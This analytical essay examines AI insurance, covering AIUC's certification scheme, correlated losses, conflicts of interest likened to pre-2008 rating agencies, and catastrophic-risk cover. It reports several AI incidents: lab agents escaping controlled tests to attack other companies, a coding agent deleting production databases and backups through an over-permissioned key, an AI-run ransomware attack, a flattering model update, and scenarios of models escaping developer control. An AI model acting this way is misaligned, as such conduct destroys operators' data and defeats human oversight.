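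If the tester automates the tests and finds no mistakes in 100,000 conversations, the upper figure falls to about $15,000 by the same reasoning. But it is hard to write 100,000 realistic customer conversations and to judge every answer correctly.

Real use soon provides better data than any test. The retailer's agent has more than 80,000 conversations a month, and its logs record what customers ask. The report recommends that insurers get usage data from the companies that supply the underlying models, much as some car insurers track how people drive. The data could include how often a supplier's filters block a request. This would help estimate the share of requests that are hostile, although it would miss attacks that the filters didn't recognise. Logs can also miss mistakes that don't involve an attack because, as the report points out, an agent can appear to work normally while it gives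 plausible wrong answers.

Usage data would also keep the exposure figure current. AIUC's partners have seen agent usage jump when a company moves from a trial to full operation. If the retailer's million conversations become five million halfway through the policy, a premium based on its revenue won't reflect the change.

A claim can take a year or more to reach an insurer's pricing models, and by then the agent involved may be outdated. This is the best argument for pricing from tests, which can be run on the current agent. The delay also suggests that an established insurer's private records will give it less of an advantage in AI than in car insurance.

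AIUC has tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use, as road-safety statisticians do with deaths per mile. In an appendix to the report, it estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per use fell by around 80%.

The trend is encouraging, but the measure is crude because it mixes real harm with misuse that AI companies blocked and rests on three yearly figures. An insurer's payouts also depend on the total number of losses, which may still be growing, and rise when individual losses are larger. The report contrasts Air Canada's refund with later lawsuits over deaths, some of which could, by its estimate, settle for tens of millions of dollars.

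### Paying by a fixed trigger

Insurers could speed up some payments with a parametric trigger, which releases a fixed sum when a defined event occurs. Suppose a policy pays $100,000 whenever the retailer's agent is offline for six hours. A monitoring service can confirm the outage the same day, and nobody has to work out how many sales the retailer lost.

The fixed sum won't match the real loss, a mismatch insurers call basis risk. Six hours offline might cost the retailer $300,000 in the week before Christmas and $5,000 on a quiet Tuesday. The report describes the same kind of cover for farmers, whose policies pay according to rainfall rather than the size of their harvest. This cover works well for outages because a machine can measure them, but it works badly for a wrong answer about refunds because somebody still has to decide whether the answer was wrong.

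### When one failure hits every client

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, and each client has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. The insurer can expect to pay $1 million a year in total. This is true whether the clients fail separately or all depend on one AI model whose failure would hit every one of them. The danger to the insurer is very different:

| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
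|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing $100 million | Practically zero | 1% |
| Money needed to survive a 1-in-200-year loss | $4 million | $100 million |

The last row matters because regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, the insurer must earn them $320,000 a year in the first case and $8 million in the second. Each client would then pay $3,200 or $80,000 on top of its own expected loss of $10,000. Few would pay the second price, so correlated losses can destroy a market even when the average loss is small.

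An insurer exposed to this shared failure also looks successful until it happens. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. A few good years would therefore be weak evidence that an AI insurer had priced its policies correctly.

Real AI insurance falls between the two columns. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models businesses use, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services behind AI agents. A fault at one supplier can therefore affect thousands of clients at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after users complained that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions.

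The report also gives reasons to think correlation is manageable for now. Many developers keep a second supplier's model ready as a backup, and AI companies usually fix known weaknesses quickly. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread from agent to agent, but according to the report, none is known to have caused a major loss. The report forecasts that the danger will grow as businesses rely more heavily on a few suppliers and more agents deal directly with one another.

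An Aon executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine thinks the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI supplier's error. Insurers therefore keep coverage limits low and sometimes exclude failures of the underlying model. The report supports such exclusions for now.

That advice creates a problem for the buyer. The report lists outages, defects and hallucinations as examples of model failures to exclude, but protection from hallucinations is one of the main reasons to buy AI insurance. If an agent invents a refund policy, the insurer may blame the model and refuse to pay, while the client blames its own faulty settings. The report says investigators often can't tell who is right without detailed records. It suggests asking the model the same question without the client's settings to see whether it makes the same mistake, but adds that few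 claims will be large enough to justify the work.

Insurers and policyholders can also disagree about how many losses occurred. Suppose the airline in the larger version of the Air Canada case has a policy that pays up to C$5 million per loss, after the airline pays the first C$10,000 of each. If the 10,000 wrong answers are separate losses, each is below C$10,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If they are a single loss of C$6.5 million, the insurer pays the full C$5 million. Insurers fought over the same issue, with billions of dollars at stake, after the attack on the Twin Towers, which could be counted as one event or two. The report suggests that AI policies should specify in advance whether similar mistakes with a common cause count as one loss.

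### The ElevenLabs policy

AIUC announced the ElevenLabs policy on 11 February 2026. According to the announcement, the policy can cover the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving a caller incorrect information. ElevenLabs' AIUC-1 certification included more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the policy but doesn't name them. Its announcement also omits the limit, price and exclusions, and leaves unclear whether each customer is covered automatically or has to arrange cover. AIUC has advertised limits of up to $50 million for its insurance in general, but this policy's limit may differ. The announcement mentions no claims either, though the policy was probably too new for any to have been made.

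The missing terms matter because ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million voice agents. If a fault in the platform caused 1% of them to make one $500 mistake each, the losses would come to $15 million. A policy with a $50 million limit might cover all of that, but one that excluded failures affecting many customers at once might pay nothing. The 5,000 simulations aren't enough to predict what would happen at that scale, particularly because each customer gives its agents different instructions and tools.

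Kvist said in the announcement that ElevenLabs was "the first company to prove this model works at scale." The policy shows that at least one insurer was willing to accept AIUC's tests as a basis for cover, which is an achievement for a new company. Whether the model works depends on whether premiums are adequate and insurers pay valid claims, and the policy was too new to show either.

### After the agents escaped

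In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from controlled tests and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. The attacks caused no reported damage, but they made insurers check whether their policies would have paid. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published on 27 August, reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording.

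Insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. QBE told Reuters that it treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and that it still covers conventional cyber incidents when AI causes them. Stewarts expects brokers and policyholders to resist AI exclusions fiercely, because a cyber policy that didn't pay for attacks by AI would lose much of its value.

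These clarifications help most when an outsider's agent breaks in, as happened to Hugging Face. It is harder to tell which policy covers a loss caused by a company's own agent. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. No intruder was involved; the agent had broken safety rules by using an access key with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a cyber policy may not pay in such a case, because it is written for cases where someone got in without permission.

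AIUC-1's requirement to keep an agent from taking unauthorised actions is aimed at failures like this one. A company with tight permissions and separate backups is a better risk on almost any view of how AI will develop, and an underwriter can check both without a loss history.

AI can also change what an ordinary attack costs. Artzt and deVadoss describe an incident from early July in which, according to the security firm Sysdig, an AI agent carried out an entire ransomware attack. The agent encrypted and destroyed a database, then discarded the only key. Cyber insurers often help clients negotiate with criminals, but paying this ransom could not have restored the data, so the victim had to rely on the parts of its cover that pay for lost data and interrupted business.

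Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. An executive at Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that one would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, such as buying $2 million of unwanted stock. Some insurers may not consider this a cyber event, in which case the company would need E&O insurance without an AI exclusion, or a specialist AI policy that covers its own losses.

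### The competing specialists

Reuters reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL sell cover for risks such as hallucinations, underperforming models and copyright infringement. They compete with AIUC and with general insurers that are adding AI to their existing policies.

The size of the market left for specialist insurers depends on how much those existing policies already cover, and the specialists disagree about that. Klaimee, a start-up that insures AI agents, claims in its launch text that neither cyber nor E&O insurance will cover an agent's failures. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Reuters that some losses from AI agents "will absolutely fall within cyber policies". His account is more credible because it fits what QBE says about its own cover and because he would gain more by agreeing with Klaimee.

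Klaimee also promises to evaluate, certify and insure an agent in under 24 hours, while AIUC's certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Automation may explain some of the difference, and a small start-up with a simple agent may not need weeks of work. But cyber insurers with demanding application forms lost business to those with easier ones, and the same could happen in AI insurance. To choose sensibly between the two companies, a buyer would need to know how well each one's test scores predict later losses, and agents insured in 2025 and 2026 have had little time to provide evidence of this.

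## Whether a company can set the standard, run the tests and sell the insurance

Until there are enough insurance claims to show how well AIUC's tests predict losses, buyers have to trust its judgement, and AIUC has a financial interest in that judgement. It writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. The companies it certifies pay it for this work, and it also expects to earn money when they buy insurance.

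Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, calls the combination of these roles the most consequential of his three concerns about the scheme. He cites Zack Korman, a security researcher, who has argued that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser doesn't list the steps, but they are easy to infer. A demanding requirement in the standard may put off paying clients. A strict auditor may fail clients who would otherwise renew with AIUC. When AIUC helps a client repair its agent and then retests it, AIUC is judging the results of its own advice. If it refuses a certificate, it risks losing both next year's fee and a possible insurance customer.

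The auditors have a similar problem, because the client chooses them and they want to be hired again. They also need AIUC's accreditation, so one that thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to criticise the company that lets it do the work.

AIUC's investors create another conflict of interest. Konrad (2025) noted in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that Meta could become an indirect shareholder in AIUC, since it was reportedly buying a large stake in Friedman's fund. This matters little while AIUC certifies customer-service agents, but it would matter more if AIUC certified the underlying models, which Dattani has said the scheme could cover. Some of AIUC's owners would then have a stake in the companies it was judging.

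### What went wrong at the rating agencies

The closest precedent Zeltser gives is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks were bundling thousands of mortgages into securities and needed good ratings to sell them. The bank paid for the rating and could show the same deal to several agencies before choosing one.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of mortgages. One agency is willing to give its top rating to $750 million of the resulting securities, and another to $800 million. Top-rated securities sell for more, so the bank hires the second agency, and the first loses the fee because it was more cautious. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors bore the losses. Standard & Poor's and Moody's paid large legal settlements in 2015 and 2017, about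 a decade after they had collected the fees.

AIUC's clients also pay for their own assessment, but they can't shop around as freely. They can choose among at least seven auditing firms. Sensiba, one of the seven, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others, and BSI also offers the audit. But every client has to pass AIUC's technical tests, so a client can't find a more lenient tester without giving up AIUC-1.

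Companies also have few alternatives to AIUC-1 for now. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by a company that sells AI security testing, calls it the only published standard built for agents that includes both independent certification and adversarial testing. Mindgard expects rivals, most likely from NIST or ISO. Klaimee already promises to issue its own certificate within a day. Labenz, who once worked briefly in financial services, told the founders that the rating agencies went wrong because they competed for clients, and a dissatisfied client could always threaten to go elsewhere. If he is right, AIUC's standards will come under more pressure as its market grows.

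Kvist cited Moody's to the Cosmos Institute as a warning, but he may also have used it as a model. In a loose summary of his February 2026 interview, TBPN Digest describes AIUC-1 as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings.

### Kvist's reply

When Labenz brought up the rating agencies on The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist said insurance would stop AIUC from lowering its standards because it gives the company "skin in the game". He said Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, so it didn't have to absorb the risks it had helped create when the crisis came. His example of a better arrangement was Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers set up and paid for.

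Some companies in the 2008 crisis did have the stake that Kvist describes. The insurer AIG and specialist bond insurers such as Ambac had guaranteed mortgage securities, so they had to pay when the securities failed. They still misjudged the risk. AIG needed a government rescue, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. A financial stake gives a company a reason to judge risk carefully, but the company also needs data, and mortgage securities were too new to have much of a record, as AI agents are now.

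Kvist's reply also depends on how large AIUC's stake is. Dattani said in the same interview that AIUC would become a managing general agent. Insurers would carry the losses and pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies. After large losses, AIUC would get much less or nothing. He said it made sense to leave the risk with established insurers because they spread it across many kinds of business and can raise capital more cheaply.

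Dattani was describing a plan, and AIUC doesn't appear to have since confirmed that the arrangement is in force or disclosed its share of the profit. Mindgard wrote in 2026 that AIUC already works this way, citing unnamed media reports, and named Beazley as one of the insurers without giving a source. By contrast, Lloyd's *Armilla AI* publicly identifies AIUC's rival Armilla as a managing general agent and a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's has approved to issue policies on behalf of its insurers. AIUC probably does have some such arrangement, since other insurers offer the ElevenLabs policy, but outsiders can't tell how much AIUC would lose if claims on that policy were high.

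According to Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, possibly with an additional commission that depends on losses, whereas Dattani mentioned only pay linked to profit. This difference matters because an ordinary commission rewards selling more insurance, whether or not the clients are safe.

### What it costs to certify a weak client

Suppose AIUC charges a client $80,000 a year for certification and gets 20% of the insurers' underwriting profit (premiums minus claims and expenses). The client's agent has become less safe since last year and should fail when the certificate comes up for renewal, but the client will leave if AIUC refuses to renew it.

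If AIUC certifies the agent anyway, the insurers price the policy as though the agent deserved certification, and their expected losses are $40,000 higher than the premium allows for. This reduces AIUC's share of the profit by $8,000, but AIUC keeps the $80,000 fee.

Some of the fee goes on doing the work. If testing and staff cost $50,000, AIUC keeps $30,000, which is still nearly four times what it loses. The result changes only if AIUC bears far more of the extra losses:

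| AIUC's share of the extra losses | Cost to AIUC | Gain or loss from certifying |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the client has no insurance | $0 | Gains $30,000 |
| 20% | $8,000 | Gains $22,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | Gains $10,000 |
| 75% | $30,000 | Breaks even |
| 100% | $40,000 | Loses $10,000 |

The break-even point depends on the invented figures, and AIUC's best choice would change if the client were much more dangerous. If certifying the client added $400,000 to expected losses, a 20% share would cost AIUC $80,000, and it would be better off refusing. So the profit share discourages AIUC from certifying terrible products but not mediocre ones.

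The details of the contract matter too. If AIUC also earned an ordinary 15% commission, it would collect $15,000 on the weak client's $100,000 premium, which would more than make up for the $8,000. In a year when the insurers have already lost money on AIUC's clients, AIUC's share of the profit is zero, so another weak client costs it nothing. Insurers can deal with this by deducting one year's losses from the next year's profit before they pay out a share. AIUC hasn't said whether its partners do this.

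A profit share can also work against the policyholder. If the insurers successfully refuse a $1 million claim, their profit is $1 million higher and AIUC's share is $200,000 higher. According to a Lloyd's guide for start-ups, managing general agents handle claims as well as underwriting for insurers, so AIUC might have a say in such a decision. Large insurers dispute claims all the time, so Dattani's statement that AIUC's partners had "never failed to pay out a claim" in hundreds of years is hard to take literally. A better protection is that a well-publicised refusal would make the next client less willing to buy.

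### Whether the insurers would leave

Kvist added that if losses are large, the insurers won't want to work with AIUC, and it will go out of business.

This is a much stronger incentive than the profit share. Suppose AIUC's future is worth $100 million to its owners. They gain $22,000 by certifying the weak client, so they lose money on average if doing so raises the chance of ruin by more than about one in 4,500. The assumed value seems reasonable, since TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports in *AIUC-1* that the company has raised about €47 million, including about €34 million in the latest round. The latter figure also suggests that the $40 million Neely reported was new money.

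But Moody's had even more to lose. It was worth well over $10 billion before the crisis and still gave top ratings to securities that didn't deserve them. No single rating looked likely to ruin the company, and refusing a top rating had an immediate cost. AIUC would face the same temptation, and its investors would press it to issue more certificates. The losses might also take years to appear. If one serious failure is likely every ten years, AIUC could be lax for several years before its insurers had much reason to complain.

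Moody's survived partly because many investors were legally required to use ratings, or had written them into their own rules. AIUC has no such protection, so a bank could stop asking for AIUC-1 the day after a certified agent caused a scandal. Kvist's second argument is therefore more convincing now than it would be if the law made AIUC's certificate compulsory.

The insurers can best notice a decline because they can compare AIUC's test results with claims from many clients, while a single retailer sees only its own agent. But AIUC might survive losing one insurer. A Lloyd's (2021) guide says that a coverholder may have agreements with several of the firms that manage insurers at Lloyd's. If AIUC had a similar arrangement, it could replace an unhappy partner with one that wanted to grow in AI, as long as it could explain the losses.

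### Clients with a certificate but no insurance

The certificate and the insurance are separate products. Mindgard says companies may buy the insurance after they are certified, so they can also decline it. Dattani thinks makers of low-risk products could reasonably do that.

The first half of Kvist's reply doesn't apply to a client without insurance. AIUC collects the fee, but neither it nor its insurers pay if the agent fails. AIUC is in much the same position as Moody's, with only its reputation to protect.

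This must have been the normal case early on, because AIUC announced the first policy based on AIUC-1 more than six months after launching the standard. It hasn't published how many of its certified clients have bought insurance since.

An insurer's judgement may also be most useful for the clients that go without insurance. One client may decline it because its product only writes marketing copy, while another may have passed the tests but found no insurer willing to cover it at a reasonable price. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell the two apart. AIUC could solve this by stating on each certificate whether the agent is insured and up to what limit, and by reporting when an insurer has refused cover.

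Even for insured clients, AIUC has a stake only in losses that the policy covers. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, AIUC loses no commission when the model fails. It also loses none when an agent harms strangers to whom the client owes nothing.

### Who checks the auditors

AIUC approves the auditors in stages. Sensiba says its provisional accreditation means a "witness audit" is under way, with full accreditation to follow. In a witness audit, an accreditor watches the firm audit a real client. Recognised accreditation bodies also do this, and it is a sensible test of the firm's competence. It is less useful as a test of independence if the accreditor also earns fees from the client.

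The auditing firms have outside accreditation, but for a different standard, ISO 42001. Schellman says it was the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved to certify companies against that standard. Sensiba followed in May 2025. BSI holds accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies. These approvals are good evidence that the firms know how to run an audit. They don't mean that ANAB or anyone else has examined AIUC-1 or how AIUC applies it, and a buyer could easily miss the difference when the accreditations and AIUC-1 appear on the same web page.

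Schellman says it keeps conflicts of interest out of its findings by giving no advice. That is true of Schellman's part of the work, but AIUC helps some clients install safeguards and also runs the attacks that test them. Konrad expected AIUC to offer managed services as well as testing and auditing, which would mean assessing even more of its own work.

Other certifiers avoid this. UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* carries a notice that the company, a successor to Underwriters Laboratories, can't consult for several groups of medical-device makers that it certifies. International rules generally forbid product certifiers to advise the clients they certify. AIUC would therefore probably have to give up some of its hands-on help, or move it to a separate company, before an outside body would accredit it. This would hurt small start-ups most,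 because they need the help.

### Safeguards that would answer the critics

Several changes would reduce the conflicts, and AIUC has adopted some of them in part:

| Safeguard | What it would do | Where AIUC stands |
|---|---|---|
| Separate auditors | Stop AIUC from judging all the evidence alone | Adopted, but AIUC accredits them |
| Outside accreditation | Let another body suspend a careless certifier or auditor | No sign of it for AIUC-1 |
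| Separate testers | Show whether AIUC's results hold up | AIUC runs the certification tests itself |
| Published failure rates | Let buyers see how hard it is to pass | A few figures from interviews, but no dataset |
| Retained losses | Make AIUC pay when certified agents fail | A planned share of profits, with losses left to insurers |
| A public rule for failed retests | Make it harder to excuse a valued client | None published, according to Mindgard |

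There are smaller signs of openness. The text of AIUC-1 is public, so critics can read the requirements and object to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an outside organisation, also lists some certificates. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* includes an AIUC-1 entry for Alpharun, which makes AI sales-coaching software. Buyers can use the registry to confirm that a certificate exists, but not to judge whether AIUC should have issued it.

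Adding a second tester would probably be the best value, and AIUC could keep its other roles. According to TecnoAndroid, AI already runs and analyses AIUC's roughly 5,000 test scenarios, with people making the final check, so repeating a sample should be fairly cheap. If another firm repeated 500 of those scenarios on one in ten certified agents and found similar failure rates, most of the worry about lenient testing would disappear.

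Publishing results would cost even less. AIUC could report how many applicants failed or withdrew, how often attacks succeeded before and after repairs, and how many certified agents later caused a claim. Rating agencies have long published how often the bonds in each grade default, and those figures made their ratings of ordinary companies easier to trust. The figures helped little with the new mortgage securities, which had hardly any history. For the same reason, AIUC's early figures wouldn't prove much, but they would become more useful every year.

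AIUC can afford to bear only a small share of the losses it insures. Bearing all of a single claim at its advertised limit of $50 million would use up nearly everything it has raised. A 5% share of that claim would cost it $2.5 million, a large loss but one it could survive. Yet in the example of the weak client, 5% of the extra losses is only $2,000 a year. With the $8,000 of lost profit, that makes $10,000, far less than the $30,000 AIUC keeps from the fee.

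Changing who pays the fee would help more. If the insurers chose and paid the tester, AIUC would no longer lose $80,000 by failing a client, although it would still lose its share of the profit on that client's policy. The insurers would pass the cost on through premiums, and companies that wanted only a certificate would still have to pay for their own tests.

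## Whether insurance can reach catastrophic risks

AIUC advertises coverage limits of up to $50 million, which would cover a serious data leak but not the damage from an AI system that disables a power grid. Kvist wants insurance to cover both. In the July 2025 essay he wrote with Dattani and Wang, insurers start with agents, whose failures cost thousands or millions of dollars, and learn from them how to test and price AI. As insurers gain confidence, they raise their limits and eventually cover the companies that build the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, for billions.

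### From agents to laboratories and data centres

The essay's targets are $100 billion or more of investment over five years, at least $25 billion of cover for model developers, and limits above $10 billion for data centres. The investment target is the hardest to check, because it isn't clear which spending should count towards it.

Cover for model developers was still far short of the target in late 2026. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only about an eightieth of the target. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* put typical limits for firms that build products on the models in the tens of millions of dollars in July 2026. It forecasts limits in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards, which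 they have barely begun to do.

The $25 billion is probably also more than one developer could get from commercial insurers. Trout estimates that even the largest buyers, such as airlines and nuclear operators, can't get more than about $20 billion. Several developers could hold $25 billion between them.

Insurance for data centres is closer to its target. By early 2026 the brokers Marsh and Aon had each arranged more than $2 billion of cover for data centre projects. Most of it is conventional insurance against fire, storms and broken equipment, which are risks insurers have plenty of records on. This does little to support Kvist's argument about safety, because an insurer covering a building against fire has no reason to check whether an AI model running there could help someone make a weapon.

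Existing liability policies also leave out much of what would make an AI disaster catastrophic. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. To insure catastrophic AI risk, insurers would therefore have to cover risks they deliberately excluded, as well as raise their limits.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

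Kvist's model for the highest layers is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to get a nuclear power industry started. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers couldn't estimate what a meltdown would cost. The Act required liability cover and capped what the industry could owe for one accident. In 1975 Congress added a pool through which the whole industry shares the cost of a large accident.

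The Act also channels liability to the reactor's operator. The operator's cover pays whether the operator, the builder or a parts supplier caused the accident, so neighbours don't have to work out who was to blame. In a serious accident, the operator also gives up many of its usual legal defences.

Suppose an accident does $30 billion of damage to the public. The money would come in this order:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
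|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all US reactors, up to about $166 million for each reactor | About $15.8 billion |
| Above the cap | Nobody, until Congress decides | About $13.7 billion |

(*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives about $13 billion for the second layer, which seems to predate an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

The law commits Congress to review the accident and, after the president has sent it a plan, take whatever action it judges necessary to compensate the public. This is a weaker commitment than in Kvist's account, where the government pays whatever is left, because Congress could argue for years while the victims wait. Kvist's description fits the original Act better, since in 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. Congress later phased that promise out. Trout says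 it did so to avoid charity hazard, the tendency to take less care when one expects a government rescue.

### Who paid for Three Mile Island

The essay also says that private insurance fully covered the cleanup after a reactor partly melted down at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, but this claim mixes up two kinds of insurance.

The operator's liability insurers paid people outside the plant, including families who had evacuated. According to federal records, the insurers spent about $71 million in total, including legal costs. They paid evacuees quickly and had ample cover, so this part of the system worked as Kvist says.

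The cleanup was a separate cost that fell on the plant's owner. It took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. The owner's property insurance paid its limit of $300 million. The rest came from the owner and its customers, other utilities, the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and the federal government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which lists Kvist as an author, correctly says that after the accident nuclear operators realised they carried "large uninsured first-party risks", meaning risks to their own property.

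The accident is a bigger problem for Kvist than the mistake about the bill, because it happened after Price-Anderson had been in force for 22 years, when private insurers already covered the operators' liability. Trout admits that sceptics have a point here, but adds that nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without those insurers.

Safety improved most clearly after the industry created two bodies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is the plant owners' mutual insurer. An owner must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. NEIL would give Kvist a better nuclear precedent than Price-Anderson for insurers making an industry safer.

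Either precedent would be hard to copy because there are few leading AI developers. About 95 reactors share the second layer of Price-Anderson. Five AI developers would have to promise more than $3 billion each to create a pool of the same size. They would also have to pay just after a catastrophe had frightened away their customers and investors.

### Whether the climb teaches insurers what they need

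Catastrophes don't build up a claims record as a refund agent's small, frequent losses do. Suppose a developer's routine failures cost $10 million a year, and it also has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The possible catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, ten times as much as the routine failures, but will probably never appear in the insurer's records.

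If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. The insurer would still probably go ten years without such a claim, so it could charge a tenth of what it should for all that time without noticing.

Selling more policies doesn't solve this either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that when one loss can dwarf all the others, adding policies increases the insurer's risk faster than its premium income.

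The report still calls the market for agents the "proving ground" for insuring the developers of the underlying models. This is partly right, because insurers can use the same auditors, incident reports and testing methods for both. An insurer that has learned to check whether a safeguard works on a refund agent has learned something useful about checking a laboratory's safeguards. But the losses from agents are a poor guide to catastrophic losses. An insurer can learn almost nothing from ten thousand mistaken refunds about how likely a model is to escape from its developer's control, because the causes, the safeguards and the people harmed are all different.

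Kvist answers doubts about pricing by pointing out that someone always carries the risk. If no insurer covers a $100 billion catastrophe, victims and taxpayers carry the risk without charging anyone for it or inspecting anything. This is a good argument for trying to estimate the risk and for making developers pay towards it, but it doesn't give a private insurer a reason to sell the policy, since the insurer can leave the risk with the public.

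### What a capped policy buys

Neither a company nor its insurer can pay more than it owns, so most policies for catastrophic risks would have a limit far below the possible damage. Kvist replies that capped insurance still leads to oversight, because an insurer that stands to lose $1 billion will want to inspect the developer even if the full damage would be $100 billion.

He is right, but the cap also limits how much oversight the insurer will pay for. Take the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and suppose a safeguard would halve it. Preventing half of the expected harm is worth $50 million a year to the public. How much it is worth to the insurer depends on the limit:

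| Policy limit | Yearly saving to the insurer | Would it pay $300,000 for the safeguard? | Would it pay $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $25,000 | No | No |
| $1 billion | $500,000 | Yes | No |
| $25 billion | $12.5 million | Yes | No |

An insurer with a $1 billion coverage limit would have reason to pay for some inspections and tests. Even with the essay's $25 billion limit, it wouldn't have enough at stake to pay for a $20 million safeguard that is well worth having. The insurer could require the developer to pay, but a developer free to go without insurance would probably refuse. Capped cover is somewhat useful for finding cheap precautions that a developer has overlooked, but much less effective at making it adopt expensive ones.

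Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. Both Trout and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accept that no institution can insure against it, but express the hope that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes will help prevent it. This seems reasonable for some causes. The safeguards that could stop a model from escaping its developer's control and doing $5 billion of damage would also matter in a worse escape, so an insurer that covers the smaller escape has reason to strengthen protection against both. The hope is weaker for dangers that cause no smaller disasters first.

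Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters too large for private insurers. No payout could follow extinction, so in that case the premium would work as a tax that gives developers a reason to lower the risk. Someone would still have to estimate the risk to set the premium.

Insurance is also limited against deliberate misuse. Terrorists can't insure their attacks, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal use of AI. An insurer could cover a developer whose poor safeguards let a terrorist use its model, and could demand better safeguards, but it would have little influence over the terrorist, who can switch to an uninsured model.

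### Estimating a disaster that hasn't happened

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites nuclear insurers as evidence that insurers can price a risk with very little experience of it. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of running a reactor, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one for every 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate to be roughly the right order of magnitude. With 70 reactors running, the insurers' rate implies a serious incident about every six years, and the government's about one every 290 years.

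The insurers did well, and unlike the government's analysts, they had money at stake. But they estimated how often serious incidents happen, which is easier than estimating how much the worst one would cost. They were also inspecting a few designs of a machine that changed much more slowly than AI does.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating the risk of catastrophes that nobody has observed. It argues that the main difficulty is imagining them, because analysts can't give a probability to a disaster they haven't thought of, and people tend to think only of disasters like those they have already seen. One group therefore writes detailed stories of how a catastrophe might unfold, including what could have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates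 and send the writers back to look for what is missing.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. This makes sense, because writers who knew which stories an underwriter would dismiss might stop writing them. The method should also reveal more dangers than waiting for claims.

Detailed scenarios can't make the probability estimates reliable. If one underwriter gives a $100 billion scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is either $1 billion or $10 million a year. Averaging the two hides the disagreement without settling it. The scenarios may be more useful to a safety engineer, who can check whether the safeguards in them exist, than to someone setting a premium.

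*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that modelling firms and regulators do similar work. Each scenario should define the event precisely, trace how losses would spread, and estimate the loss that insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years. It also suggests that governments share summary scores from their classified tests of AI models. This could help a great deal, because private testers can't easily find out how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

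### The $100 billion scenario

AIUC's scenario of an AI disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage also appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper says the disaster could cost the United States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years if insurers, businesses and investors all retreated from AI and regulators clamped down.

The report's account of this retreat draws on published scenarios for catastrophic cyberattacks and on the attacks of 11 September 2001, rather than on a formal model. By its figures, in 2026 dollars, the 2001 attacks caused about $42 billion in property damage and $14 billion in loss of life, and about $150 billion in total losses including lost economic output. Afterwards insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so aircraft stayed on the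 ground and construction projects stopped until the government stepped in.

The comparison supports the idea that a frightened insurance market makes a disaster worse. It doesn't support a loss of trillions. The 2001 total was less than three times the direct damage, whereas $100 billion growing into $3 trillion would be a thirtyfold increase. (The two totals don't measure exactly the same thing, but that can't account for a tenfold gap.)

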